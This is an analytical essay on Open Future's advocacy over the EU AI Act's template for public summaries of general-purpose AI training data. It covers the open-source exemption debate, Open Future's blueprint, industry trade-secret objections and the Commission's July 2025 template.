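# Open Future's campaign on the EU AI Act training-data transparency template

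## The duty to summarise training data, and Open Future's objection to the open-source exemption

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI, in force since 1 August 2024. It places some duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini are examples. A provider is the company or project that places such a model on the EU market. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to publish a summary of the content they used to train their models, which Article 53(1)(d) says must be "sufficiently detailed". The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that also enforces the rules on these models, provides the template for the summary. Article 53 doesn't specify how much detail is sufficient, and Open Future, a small European digital-policy organisation,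 has campaigned since 2024 for the template to require a high level of detail.

Open Future is a Dutch nonprofit foundation funded mainly by grants. Its *Transparency* page lists the Mozilla Foundation as a past funder that gave $50,000 in 2024 for work on this part of the Act. Open Future's eventual demands reflect the backgrounds of its directors of policy and research. Paul Keller, the director of policy, ran advocacy on the EU's 2019 copyright directive for Communia, a network that defends the public domain, according to Open Future's *Paul Keller* page. Zuzanna Warso, the director of research, is a human rights lawyer who spent more than eight years at Poland's Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, according to Open Future's *Zuzanna Warso* page.

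### From a proposed ban to a summary

The duty began as a compromise about copyright. On 19 April 2023, more than 40 associations and trade unions of writers, photographers, musicians and actors wrote to the EU's lawmakers in *Authors and Performers Call for Safeguards Around Generative AI* (Authors' Rights Initiative, 2023). Nine days later, Reuters reported that the European Parliament had added a disclosure duty to its draft of the Act within the previous two weeks (Mukherjee, Foo and Coulter, 2023, *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI*). According to Reuters' source, some members had first wanted to ban training on copyrighted material altogether but had settled for transparency. In *Sufficiently detailed*, Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) also trace the duty to Parliament's amendments, which they attribute to rightsholders' complaints.

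How rightsholders could use a summary depends on the 2019 directive. Its Article 4 lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material, provided that they have lawful access to the works and the rightsholder has not opted out by reserving them. The AI Act treats training as a form of this mining, and Article 53(1)(c) obliges providers to have a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs. But a novelist who has opted out cannot tell whether an AI company respected that choice unless the company discloses where its text came from. Warso and colleagues describe the public summary as the means of checking both conditions.

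Parliament's first wording of the duty would have required providers to summarise only their use of *copyrighted* training data. *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, a post on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, called a version of this wording "impossible to comply with". Keller explained in Open Future's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* (2023) that providers would have had to sort protected works from public-domain ones and report on each under different rules, which nobody can do across a crawl of the web. Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) had meanwhile asked for openness about all training data, protected or not. The negotiators dropped the word "copyrighted", which made the duty workable and widened the group of people who could claim a use for the summary.

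Recital 107, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 107 Transparency obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, describes the summary as a way to help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" exercise and enforce their rights under EU law. (Recitals are the explanatory preamble of an EU law. They guide the interpretation of its articles but are not binding on their own.) The word "including" means that copyright holders are not the only parties covered, and Open Future later cited interests in privacy, research, non-discrimination and competition.

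Under the same recital, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with due account for trade secrets. The template should be simple, and a provider might list its main datasets and describe the rest in narrative form. But the people the summary is for mostly need detail. For example, if a provider writes that it used "publicly available web pages collected up to 2024", the statement may cover nine tenths of the training data without telling a photographer whether the crawler visited a particular website.

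In December 2023, in Open Future's first commentary on the deal, Keller called the summary a "relatively light requirement" and thought high-level descriptions should be enough for outsiders to judge whether a provider had lawful access to its sources. Perhaps they are enough to judge lawful access, since a subscription archive or a pirate library is recognisable by name. But an opt-out applies to particular works, and a narrative about categories of source can't show whether a provider respected it. By June 2024 Keller had co-written the brief that set out Open Future and Mozilla's blueprint, a much fuller design for the public summary.

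The public summary is the only one of Article 53's four main duties that produces a document for everyone. Technical documentation goes to the AI Office and national authorities on request, and separate information goes to companies that build on the model. The provider must also have a copyright policy in place. Margoni and King (2026) see in this arrangement a principle that sensitive information goes to a narrow audience under confidentiality, while what public accountability requires goes to the public. The dispute over open source was about which of these duties should bind a provider that gives its model away.

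### What the open-source coalition asked for

A developer who releases an AI model openly publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, under a licence that lets others use, change and redistribute them. When the AI Act was in its early drafts, such developers feared that rules written for companies would also apply to volunteers. In an analysis published the month after the EU's member states agreed their negotiating position, Open Future argued that scattered teams would struggle to comply and might face liability for uses of their models that they could not control. It also warned that a blanket exemption would create a loophole. It preferred Mozilla's proposal to exempt open models on the condition that their developers publish the information others need in order to comply.

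In July 2023, Open Future joined GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI and LAION in a position paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. GitHub and Hugging Face host most open AI development, while EleutherAI and LAION are nonprofits that train models and build datasets. The paper's five requests included a clear definition of AI components, permission to test models in real-world conditions, and assurance that sharing components in a public repository would not by itself trigger the Act.

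The coalition asked for two layers of duties on "foundation models", Parliament's term at the time for roughly what became general-purpose AI models. Every such model in use or on the market, including open ones, would have to meet baseline requirements for transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. Heavier duties would apply only to models that companies deploy commercially or that pass a threshold, which the AI Office would set and review.

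The paper listed the duties a volunteer project couldn't meet. A quality management system requires a finished product and staff who know the law, and independent auditors cost money. Projects that borrow computing time can't log the energy use of machines they don't run. It was also unclear who would keep the paperwork for ten years in a group with no legal existence, which EleutherAI had been for nearly three years. The list did not include documentation, which the six organisations called necessary to any successful open-source project because new contributors and users depend on it.

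EleutherAI and its co-signatories also had evidence that public training data helps outsiders trace a model's biases. When the portrait app Lensa produced sexualised images of women, a reporter could search LAION-5B, the public dataset used to train the app's image model, and find pictures that encouraged the behaviour. They noted that closed systems show similar biases, but that outsiders can't trace them in the same way.

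### Keller's objection

The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023. It included the two layers and added an exemption for open-source models, which the coalition paper had not asked for in that form. Keller attacked the exemption within the week in Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023).

Keller first argued that the Act's layered obligations already protected small open-source projects. Basic transparency, documentation and copyright duties applied to every general-purpose AI model. Further duties, including evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity measures, applied only to models with "systemic risk", initially those whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. No duties applied to research and development before release. A small project would therefore avoid the heavier duties whatever licence it chose, and Keller thought this left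 open-source developers enough room to work in the EU.

The exemption lifted transparency and documentation duties for open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold, but developers still had to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Keller argued that the lifted duties cover what any well-run open-source project does anyway, and they are relatively easy to meet for a developer who has already published the weights and architecture, as the exemption requires.

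If that is right, the exemption does little for good projects and mostly benefits providers who would rather not document their models. If they choose an open licence, they are now allowed to be less transparent than a company selling a closed model. Keller saw this as a "strong incentive" to adopt such licences "while violating their spirit", a practice critics call open-washing.

Keller proposed keeping the exemption for open-source AI *systems* and dropping the one for models. A system is the deployed application, such as ChatGPT, and a model is the component underneath, such as GPT-4. This change would have hurt open-source developers more than it may seem. The law firm Orrick finds in *The EU AI Act* (2024) that the systems exemption has little practical effect, because it excludes prohibited and high-risk systems and any system that deals directly with individuals or shows them AI-generated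 content. In practice, Keller was proposing to rely on the layers alone, which is consistent with the premise that they suffice.

The premise about documentation is the weaker one. The final Act also spares exempt providers from outside the EU the duty to appoint an authorised representative inside it, and a volunteer group on another continent doesn't gain a representative by documenting its work well. The harm is also a bit narrower than "less transparent" suggests, because the documents that open models are excused from providing would have gone to the AI Office and the companies building on a model, not to the public. Still, those companies include ones that have to test their own products for bias, and the argument about incentives holds despite both corrections.

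In Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024), Alek Tarkowski, its director of strategy, made a different complaint. To count as open source under the Act, a model needs a free licence and public information on its weights, architecture and usage, but not on its training data. Yet the recitals treat a model that meets these conditions as having "high levels of transparency and openness". Tarkowski thought lawmakers had trusted open developers to publish their data out of habit, but wrote that "no such norms exist". He pointed to Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which were all either open source or presented as such, and came with barely any information on their datasets.

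Tarkowski's examples do not fit well with Keller's description of open projects that document everything anyway. EleutherAI published and documented its training set, and the BigScience project released its BLOOM model with a search engine for the data, but the better-known commercial releases did neither. Only some open-source developers routinely document their data, and the exemption does not distinguish them from the rest. This weakens Keller's claim that the duties are a small burden on open developers, since some evidently prefer not to perform them. It also makes the worry about misuse of the label much more concrete.

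### The case for the exemption

Defenders of the exemption base their case on the benefits of open development to others. GitHub, which signed the joint paper, describes open source as a global public good in *How to get AI regulation right for open source* and warns against regulating upstream projects "as if they are commercial products". Its chief executive had gone to Brussels to argue for exempting developers from the Act. The official justification is similarly that open models help research, innovation and growth, and that their openness already provides much of the transparency the duties are meant to secure.

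The fear of a chilling effect was a strong argument against the text Parliament adopted in June 2023, which required every foundation model provider to have a quality management system and could be read to require outside auditors too. It is a weaker argument for the exemption that passed, because by then small projects no longer faced those burdens under the Act's layered obligations. The exemption itself spares providers from drawing up documents, keeping them current, answering requests for them and finding a representative. This paperwork is a minor burden for a company, but may not be for six people working in their evenings.

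The best defence of the missing training data comes from Jordan, who works for the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. In a discussion under the OSI's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, Jordan, who used to work for the EU, takes responsibility for creating the exemption. According to Jordan, lawmakers worry that datasets contain personal data and that the same work may carry different licences in different countries. They also worry that if open source required open data, one copyrighted image included by accident could immediately make every model trained on that dataset proprietary, with all the duties that follow.

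That is a good reason not to make the release of training data a condition, but it doesn't justify leaving out information about the data. The OSI's own definition of open-source AI requires such information when developers can't share the data itself. A critic in the same discussion doubted that even this requirement would work, arguing that providers would comply in whatever way gave them the least trouble and legal exposure, and that an "adequately detailed description" is as vague as the Act's "sufficiently detailed" summary.

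### What became law, and how the Commission reads it

Keller's remedy failed. Article 53(2) keeps the exemption for models, and the consolidated text of July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 53* shows no change to it since. The law firm Slaughter and May, in Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, sets out which duties remain:

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
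|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere, Article 54 | No | Yes |

The Act keeps the public summary for a reason that supports Tarkowski's point. It presumes that open models are highly transparent, but two recitals later, *Recital 104* states that an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set".

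The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, explain how the Commission will apply these rules. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They address open-washing mainly through conditions on the licence. A licence does not count as open-source if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a further licence once a product exceeds a set number of users. Developers may restrict dangerous uses if the terms are proportionate and don't discriminate.

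A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, requires users to buy support before they can get the model, or offers the model only on its own website in exchange for payment or advertising. Collecting users' personal data as a condition of access counts as charging, unless the data is used only for the model's security. Providers can sell optional services without losing the exemption.

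These conditions address much of Keller's worry, because a company can no longer count on the exemption by calling a restricted licence open. The guidelines also support Keller's other premise, that a size threshold can protect small developers without any exemption. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations, which is typical for a model of about a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. It raised the threshold from an earlier proposal after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which academic groups and research nonprofits had trained purely for research, did not represent what the Act should cover. Many of the projects that the coalition wanted to shield in 2023 fall below that threshold and have no obligations under Article 53, whatever their licence.

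The European Commission sets no extra training-data requirements for the open-source exemption. An exempt provider must publish the model's capabilities, limitations, types of input and output, and what a developer needs to run it. A company that releases a large model under a fully permissive licence without disclosing its data sources still qualifies, as long as the model poses no systemic risk. The public summary is then the only account of the model's training data that Article 53 requires the company to produce, for the authorities or anyone else.

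## What Open Future asked for, and the trade-secret objection

Open Future wanted the public summary to be useful to many people besides copyright holders. In the June 2024 brief, Warso and colleagues asked what people would need to know about a model's training data to defend each of the other interests that EU law protects. The blueprint attached to the brief was so detailed because this information varies a lot from one interest to another.

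### What each interest requires

Privacy comes closest to copyright. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see the personal data a company holds about them, correct it and demand its deletion. To use these rights, they first have to find out that the company may hold their data, so they need to know which sources it collected data from, when it did so and whether it anonymised the data. For example, someone whose email service belongs to an AI company would want to know whether the company trains on customers' messages.

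Some providers had claimed that they couldn't specify what personal data their training sets contained. Warso and colleagues pointed out that researchers have built search indexes over very large training sets, and that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. They also rejected the idea that privacy is safe as long as a model never repeats personal data. The European Court of Human Rights treats the mere storage of data about someone's private life as an interference with their rights. (As they concede, the human rights convention behind that case law doesn't directly bind companies.)

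Researchers need to know what the datasets cover and how the developer processed them to trace a model's behaviour to its training or repeat an experiment. People who suspect discrimination need to know which languages, regions and groups the data represents, and what the filters removed. Companies that build on a model need the same information to decide which biases to test for. Consumer organisations could use the age and coverage of the data to warn people about a model's likely errors. For children, the most important information is whether the data included harmful material and what the developer did about it.

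The Act's summary is supposed to help people exercise their rights under EU law. A request to delete personal data or a discrimination complaint fits that purpose much better than an appeal to fair competition does. Warso and colleagues argued that secrecy helps large companies secure preferential licences from publishers, while smaller rivals struggle to find good data and people who sell it. These rivals would benefit from knowing who supplied the data and whether the supplier is free to deal with others, but a start-up looking for data to buy isn't exercising any right. The treaty articles that the brief cites prohibit cartels and abuses of dominance, but they don't entitle a company to know its competitor's suppliers.

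### The blueprint

Open Future and Mozilla published the second version of *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024) in September 2024, after a workshop with experts from industry, academia and civil society. Under this proposal, every provider would first give the total size of its training data in works, tokens (the short pieces into which a model's software breaks text), datasets and gigabytes. The provider would then list every dataset, however small, with its name, its owner or curator, its modality (text, image, audio, video or code), any languages, its purpose in training and its percentage of the total.

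Each dataset would come with its sources. A source in this sense is where material originally came from, and a dataset is a processed collection made from one or more sources, so a single dataset might mix scraped web pages with licensed books. The information due would depend on the source:

- For licensed works and proprietary databases, the provider would name the source and describe the licence, including whether it is exclusive.
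- For data from its own users, it would name the products or services involved.
- For synthetic data, which AI models generate, it would explain the method.
- For scraped data, it would name its crawlers, explain how they choose pages, and publish a weighted list of the top 5 percent or 100,000 web domains for each modality.

The domain list is the most useful part for publishers, but it would have left out most websites. *EU Training Data Transparency*, a Hugging Face post by Yacine Jernite, who had advised on the blueprint, gives figures for FineWeb, a public dataset that draws on 4 million domains. The top 1,000 domains account for 13% of its pages and the top 10,000 for 28%. A list of 100,000 would cover more pages but still omit 3.9 million domains. It would include a national newspaper but almost certainly not a photographer's personal website, and the photographer couldn't tell from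 its absence whether the site had been used for training.

Jernite argues in defence that the top domains show what kind of material a developer prioritised, and that readers can investigate those sites themselves without the developer having to predict their questions. This works well for research but less well for an individual artist who has opted out, whose question even Open Future's design would often have left unanswered. The blueprint also does not specify which cut-off applies when the two differ, as they would for FineWeb, where 5 percent comes to 200,000 domains.

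For every source, providers would also give the date range and describe how they complied with copyright law, including opt-outs. If they used personal data, they would state their legal basis under the GDPR. They would explain what they did to make the data diverse and, where feasible, estimate the proportions of languages, regions and other categories.

The last part of the blueprint covers data processing. Providers would describe how they filtered material into and out of each dataset, including the metrics behind any cut-off point, and how they sampled from larger collections. They would describe their anonymisation techniques or justify not using any. They would also explain who labelled the data and how they checked the labels, and give the recruiting criteria if they crowdsourced the work.

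*Sufficiently detailed summary* (Warso, Keller and Gahntz, 2024) describes the link between sources and datasets as one of the main changes from June. Under version 1, a provider could have listed its sources and datasets separately, leaving readers unable to tell which dataset held the scraped material. Version 2 also extends the duty to the parts of a composite dataset, so a provider couldn't just list ten collections under one name.

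Version 2 omits version 1's question about whether an ethics board had reviewed the collection and processing of the data. This is a minor loss, because the answer would provide little information about whose data is in the model. Version 2 also adds a separate entry for synthetic data, the qualifier "where feasible" for the diversity estimates, and the names of crawlers. The crawler names partly make up for the short domain list, because a photographer who has kept their website's server logs can search them for a named crawler.

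### The companies' case

Companies mainly objected that such a summary would reveal trade secrets. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include some of the leading AI developers, wrote in a position paper that providers' secrets "need to be safeguarded at all costs". It argued that the exact content used to train a model is very sensitive information in a fast-moving market.

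CCIA published its own template in January 2025. CCIA's *AI Transparency* (2025) proposes that companies disclose the types of data they used, from podcasts to books, and the main sources, such as open-access archives, large public datasets or the scraping of public websites. They would also explain how they selected and used the data. The first of the template's eight principles rules out any disclosure that compromises model safety, trade secrets or the confidential information "of both model providers and third parties". A publisher that licenses its archive, for example, may want to keep the deal confidential as much as the AI company does.

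BSA, the business software trade association, took a similar line. In May 2025 it joined CCIA Europe and others in a statement, published by the internet providers' association EuroISPA (2025), that called for an "innovation-friendly approach" to the template. Later that year, BSA (2025) commented on a proposed American standard for documenting datasets and recommended a tiered approach and protection for "sensitive proprietary information". The most sensitive details could arguably go in the confidential documentation that most providers must already prepare for the AI Office, but then a photographer or a job applicant couldn't see them or act on them.

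Some objections were about feasibility, not secrecy. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper from early 2025 in the German parliament's lobby register, called parts of the template technically infeasible, such as the data collection dates for earlier models. This is plausible, because a developer who never recorded those dates can't report them now.

*The AIA Code of Practice* (Padova and Thess, 2024), a paper for CCIA on the voluntary code that providers can follow to comply with the Act, warned that very specific rules ignore differences between companies and soon become outdated. Padova and Thess wanted providers closely involved in setting the level of detail. Providers know best what is feasible, but they also have an interest in disclosing less.

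The AI Office had meanwhile received about 430 responses to a public consultation on general-purpose AI. Its slides, *Template for summary of training data* (European AI Office, 2025), show that industry opposed disclosing individual works or web addresses, specific data treatment processes, and the exact composition of the data in percentages. Rightsholders and NGOs called for work-by-work disclosure. Open Future and Mozilla took a middle position in their blueprint, which required developers to disclose the percentages and the processing but not to list individual works.

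A summary might contain little detail. In *Copyright, Compliance, and Confidentiality*, Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal (2025) offer a model answer they consider sufficiently detailed, which lists about 10 billion tokens from public news sites between 2015 and 2023, copies of Wikipedia, and a cleaned subset of social media text. They believe this would let rightsholders understand the broad scope of the content, but a newspaper couldn't tell from it whether its own site was included.

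### The two-step reply

Warso and Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation answered CCIA in Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024). They first noted that nobody had proposed publishing more than a summary of the training data. They then argued that providers should have to justify secrecy separately for each category of information. The first step would be to determine whether the information qualifies as a trade secret and, if it does, the second would be to determine whether a public interest overrides the secrecy.

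Under the Trade Secrets Directive (*Directive (EU) 2016/943*), information is a trade secret only if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Warso and Gahntz grant that AI companies go to great lengths to meet the last condition, so their argument is about the first two. They also rely on Article 1(2)(b) of the directive, which preserves EU and national rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets for reasons of public interest.

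The trade-secret objection is weakest for the names of public datasets. Warso and Gahntz argue that data anyone can download from Hugging Face can't be secret. Their argument doesn't cover a company's use of a public dataset, which can still be secret and which the company may want to hide. But a competitor gains very little from learning that a company used a well-known dataset. The public interest in disclosure is also clear, since recital 107 suggests listing the main datasets.

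Licensing deals are harder to judge. Once the parties have announced a deal, there is nothing left to protect. An unannounced deal probably qualifies as a trade secret, because disclosing it would show competitors which archives are for sale and which are already taken. The case for disclosing it anyway is mixed. A novelist whose publisher has licensed a whole catalogue may have no other way of finding out. But whether the deal is exclusive matters mostly to competitors, who have the weakest claim to the summary, and a competition authority could ask for that information in confidence. A fair result might be to publish the licensor's name and keep the terms private. The blueprint went further by including exclusivity, though it didn't mention the price.

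Developers also set filtering thresholds, such as the quality score below which they discard a web page. A default setting in an open-source tool isn't secret, and Warso and Gahntz say the same of publicly available processing tools in general. A threshold that a company has found through its own experiments is secret and quite possibly valuable. But an equality body would learn almost nothing from the number without the scoring system behind it. It needs a description of what the filter removes and why, which a provider can give without revealing the number. Warso and Gahntz allow for this when they write that detailed information about a method may deserve protection while a more general account of it does not.

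The reply rebuts CCIA's "at all costs", because EU law can require companies to disclose even genuine trade secrets. But Article 1(2)(b) of the directive only preserves disclosure requirements in other laws; it doesn't set how to weigh disclosure against secrecy. Here the other law is the AI Act, which requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary with due account for trade secrets, so how much detail is sufficient remains an open question. The directive allows the AI Office to demand a great deal of detail but doesn't oblige it to.

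The reply is weakest on the data mixture, meaning the proportions in which a developer combines its datasets. Warso and Gahntz doubt that a competitor could gain much from "high-level information about the composition of the dataset". However, the directive's definition of secrecy also covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of components, so a mixture of ten public datasets can be secret. It can also be worth a lot of money, since a rival who knows the proportions can skip the trial runs it took to find them. The blueprint also goes well beyond high-level information, since a complete list of datasets with exact percentages, filters and sampling methods comes close to instructions for reproducing the mixture.

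OpenAI's behaviour is consistent with this. It published the exact composition of the training data for GPT-3 but not for GPT-4, and the June brief cites its GPT-4 report as an example of a company admitting that it withholds such information partly for competitive reasons. Fear of lawsuits would also explain the secrecy, so this doesn't prove that the mixture is valuable. But Open Future had itself described secrecy about training data as a potentially "significant competitive advantage", and it is hard to maintain both that disclosure would help smaller rivals catch up and that the information has little value to rivals.

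Open Future therefore has to rely on the public interest to argue for disclosing the data mixture, and exact percentages don't add much to that argument. A copyright holder needs the name of the dataset, while a researcher studying bias needs to know roughly how heavily it was weighted in training, and for most such research a range would be enough.

### The January 2025 outline and Open Future's feedback

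The AI Office presented its first outline of the template on 17 January 2025 and gave stakeholders two weeks to comment. Its approach was to "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe". Providers would identify the model, report the size of the data for each modality, tick boxes for types of content such as news or photography, and describe the data's linguistic, regional and demographic characteristics. They would then provide information on six categories of source: public datasets, private datasets, scraped data, user data, synthetic data and everything else. A short final section covered opt-outs and the removal of "unwanted content".

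The AI Office was more demanding than Open Future about scraped data. It proposed that providers list the top 10% of domains for each modality, which would be 400,000 domains for a crawl the size of FineWeb. Small and medium-sized companies would list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever was lower, unless their model posed a systemic risk. The AI Office was much less demanding than Open Future about licensed data. Providers would report only the overall size of the data they had licensed from rightsholders, not the rightsholders' names or whether the licences were exclusive.

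Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), written with Mozilla, did not object to either of these points. The AI Office limited answers to 500 words per question, and Warso and Gahntz devoted most of their words to the list of datasets and to processing.

The outline required providers to name a public dataset, or a private one acquired from someone other than a rightsholder, only if it made up more than 5% of the data in its category. Warso and Gahntz objected that rightsholders and people whose personal data is in the smaller datasets would learn nothing. They also thought the threshold was easy to evade, because a provider could split Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, by language or domain ending until each piece fell below 5%. Nobody could check this without a full list. They added that a single threshold favours video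 and images, because text takes up less space and would more often fall under it.

Open Future asked for a complete list of datasets or, failing that, a much lower threshold, and a reporting method that accounts for differences between modalities. Even if no provider cheats, the 5% threshold can leave many datasets unnamed. At most 19 datasets in a category can each exceed 5%, and a provider that used 30 datasets of equal size wouldn't have to name any of them. The trade-secret objection to a complete list is fairly weak, because dataset names would reveal much less of the training recipe than percentages would.

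Four smaller requests concerned the general information:

| Objection to the outline | Change requested |
|---|---|
| Providers would give collection dates only for some of the data, which makes it hard to judge a model's reliability | A date range for every source |
| Units differ between modalities, so readers can't compare them | Gigabytes for all modalities, and tokens where applicable, for each dataset |
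| Token counts depend on how the software splits the data, and some methods misrepresent certain languages | A link to the tokenizer, the software that does the splitting, or a description of the method |
| A description of the data's overall characteristics doesn't reveal at which stage of training the developer used which data | An account of the steps taken to ensure diversity at each stage |

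On processing, Open Future welcomed the questions about opt-outs but objected that the outline did little for rights other than copyright. It had no explicit question about anonymisation and let each provider decide what counts as "unwanted". A provider that saw nothing wrong with keeping home addresses in its data could have left them out of its answer. Warso and Gahntz asked the AI Office to require as much detail as the processing part of their blueprint, and warned that the summary might otherwise become "a performative exercise". This was their most ambitious request, because it covered the filtering methods that companies most wanted to keep secret. A question about anonymisation alone would have required providers to disclose far less and met most of the privacy objection.

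## What the Commission adopted in July 2025, and Open Future's verdict

The Commission adopted the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before providers had to start using it, with a 34-point notice explaining its reasons and giving instructions. Warso published Open Future's verdict six days later. The Commission had accepted most of what Open Future said about who needs the public summary, but much less of what it said those people need to know.

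### The Commission's reasoning

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) bases its approach on the word "summary". Article 53 doesn't require a list of every work in the training data, and recital 107 calls for broad scope without technical detail. The template therefore covers all data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning, whether or not anyone holds rights in it, but providers report fairly little about each source. They can leave out material that a finished model only looks up while answering a question.

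The Commission then requires specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights meaningfully. At its best, this principle gives the most information to the people who know the least. Providers disclose almost nothing about licensed data, because a publisher that licensed its archive already knows about the deal. They disclose much more about scraping, because website owners signed no contract. Public datasets are open to anyone, and naming the large ones is a small burden for a provider.

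The data mixture stays confidential under the same principle, since exact percentages would help competitors much more than people enforcing their rights. Providers report only broad size bands, added up across all sources. (The footnote to this point contains only the words "Ref to ECJ case-law aligned with this approach", which looks like a drafter's reminder to add a citation.)

This is a good answer to the demand for exact percentages, but it works less well for private data. The Commission's category of licensed data includes deals with collecting societies and content aggregators, so the photographers and writers who made the material may never have seen a contract. People whose personal data is in a dataset bought from a data broker are worse off, since they are not party to any agreement. Yet a provider has to name such a dataset only if its use is already publicly known. By the Commission's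 own principle, these people should have received more detail than the publishers did.

### The template beside the blueprint

| Subject | Blueprint | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size | Total works, tokens, datasets and gigabytes | One of three bands for each modality |
| Public datasets | Every dataset by name, with its share of the total | Names and links for those above 3% of the public data in a modality, and a general description of the rest |
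| Licensed data | Source, licence and whether it is exclusive | Yes or no, plus the modality |
| Other private datasets | Source, any licence and whether it is exclusive | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped web domains | Weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 for each modality | Top 10%, "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable" |
| User data | The products or services it came from | Yes or no for AI conversations and for other services, plus the modality and a general description of the services |
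| Synthetic data | Method of generation | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market, and information about any others |
| Processing | Filtering, sampling, anonymisation and labelling | Measures to respect opt-outs, and a general description of how the provider removes illegal content |

The size bands are wide. The middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the largest training set in it can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. A provider may give an approximate figure in another unit instead. Because the bands apply only to the total, a researcher can't tell whether a named dataset supplied a twentieth of the text or nearly all of it.

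The adopted template comes closest to the blueprint on user data. Customers of an AI company's email service should be able to learn whether the company trained on data from that service, which is about what they would have learned under the blueprint.

The Commission asks for more on synthetic data than Open Future did. A provider that trained its model on the output of another company's model must name the other model and link to its public summary if one exists. If the other model isn't on the market, the provider may also have to describe that model's training data, so that it can't hide a data source by using an intermediate model.

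The template also includes several smaller questions that are not in the blueprint. Providers name any existing model they modified, describe how their crawlers behave at paywalls and captchas, indicate the types of website they scraped, and state whether they signed the voluntary code of practice. If they train a model further on new data that changes the summary, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

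### How much of it came from Open Future

In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Warso claims influence over three features of the template: the list of legitimate interests in the explanatory notice, the coverage of all training stages, and the division of data by source. All three resemble what Open Future proposed, but that doesn't show that Open Future was the cause. The AI Office received more than 430 responses to its 2024 consultation and later took account of comments from 111 stakeholders. Recital 107 already mentions pre-training as well as training. The European AI Office slides show that the consultation itself asked which categories of source a summary should present, and most people who work with training data would probably suggest scraped, licensed, user and synthetic data.

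The claim about legitimate interests has better support, because parts of the explanatory notice share wording with the June 2024 brief. Warso and colleagues wrote there that their blueprint sought a balance between serving people's interests meaningfully "while respecting the rights of all parties concerned" and taking account of trade secrets. The Commission describes its own balance in the same eight words, in a similarly structured sentence. It credits the idea to recital 107, but the recital doesn't contain those words. Both texts also mention letting researchers "critically evaluate the implications and limitations of" AI. Whoever drafted the notice had probably read the brief or a submission that borrowed from it.

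Warso might also have claimed some credit for the rule on public datasets. The final rule sets the threshold at 3% instead of 5%, applies it to each modality separately, and forbids splitting, which addresses much of what Open Future had objected to in January. But others had also pushed for a stricter rule. The Danish Rights Alliance reports in *EU transparency obligations for AI providers have come into force* that it had asked for the threshold to be removed altogether.

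Outsiders can't determine from the public record how much the blueprint influenced the template. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) write that the final drafting took place in private and that they had no access to the choices that shaped it. Gahntz had co-written the blueprint and was as well placed as anyone outside the Commission to trace its influence.

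### What Warso thought was lost

Warso's main complaint was that the Commission had "watered down" the substance. It had replaced precise sizes with ranges, required only minimal disclosure of licensed data, and accepted general descriptions of processing. Warso pointed out that a provider could technically comply with the question about illegal content by writing that it had used appropriate state-of-the-art filters. A researcher studying gender bias would learn nothing about how the provider had balanced its data, and people who post on social media couldn't find out whether the provider had anonymised their posts.

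The objection about processing is the strongest of these. The Commission recognises non-discrimination and scientific research as legitimate interests, but providers describe regional and demographic characteristics only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to report. The question about illegal content expressly excludes data selection meant to make a model more capable, although this may well affect whom the data represents. The Commission also narrowed January's question about "unwanted" content to content illegal under EU law. This removed the discretion Open Future had objected to, but left even less scope for reporting the information it wanted.

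The Commission states that the summary doesn't replace the information companies owe people under data protection law, so someone who wants to know about anonymisation can still use the GDPR. This only partly answers the privacy concern, because researchers have no such right to information about other people's data.

Warso blamed "strong industry lobbying" and a wider desire in Brussels for simpler rules. The sequence of drafts fits this explanation. The January outline asked for the size of the data from each category of source, including licensed data. By July, only the bands and a yes-or-no question about licences remained. Providers and business associations had commented in between. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper from the period, had also recommended "bands or categories" over precise counts, though it was discussing how to classify models.

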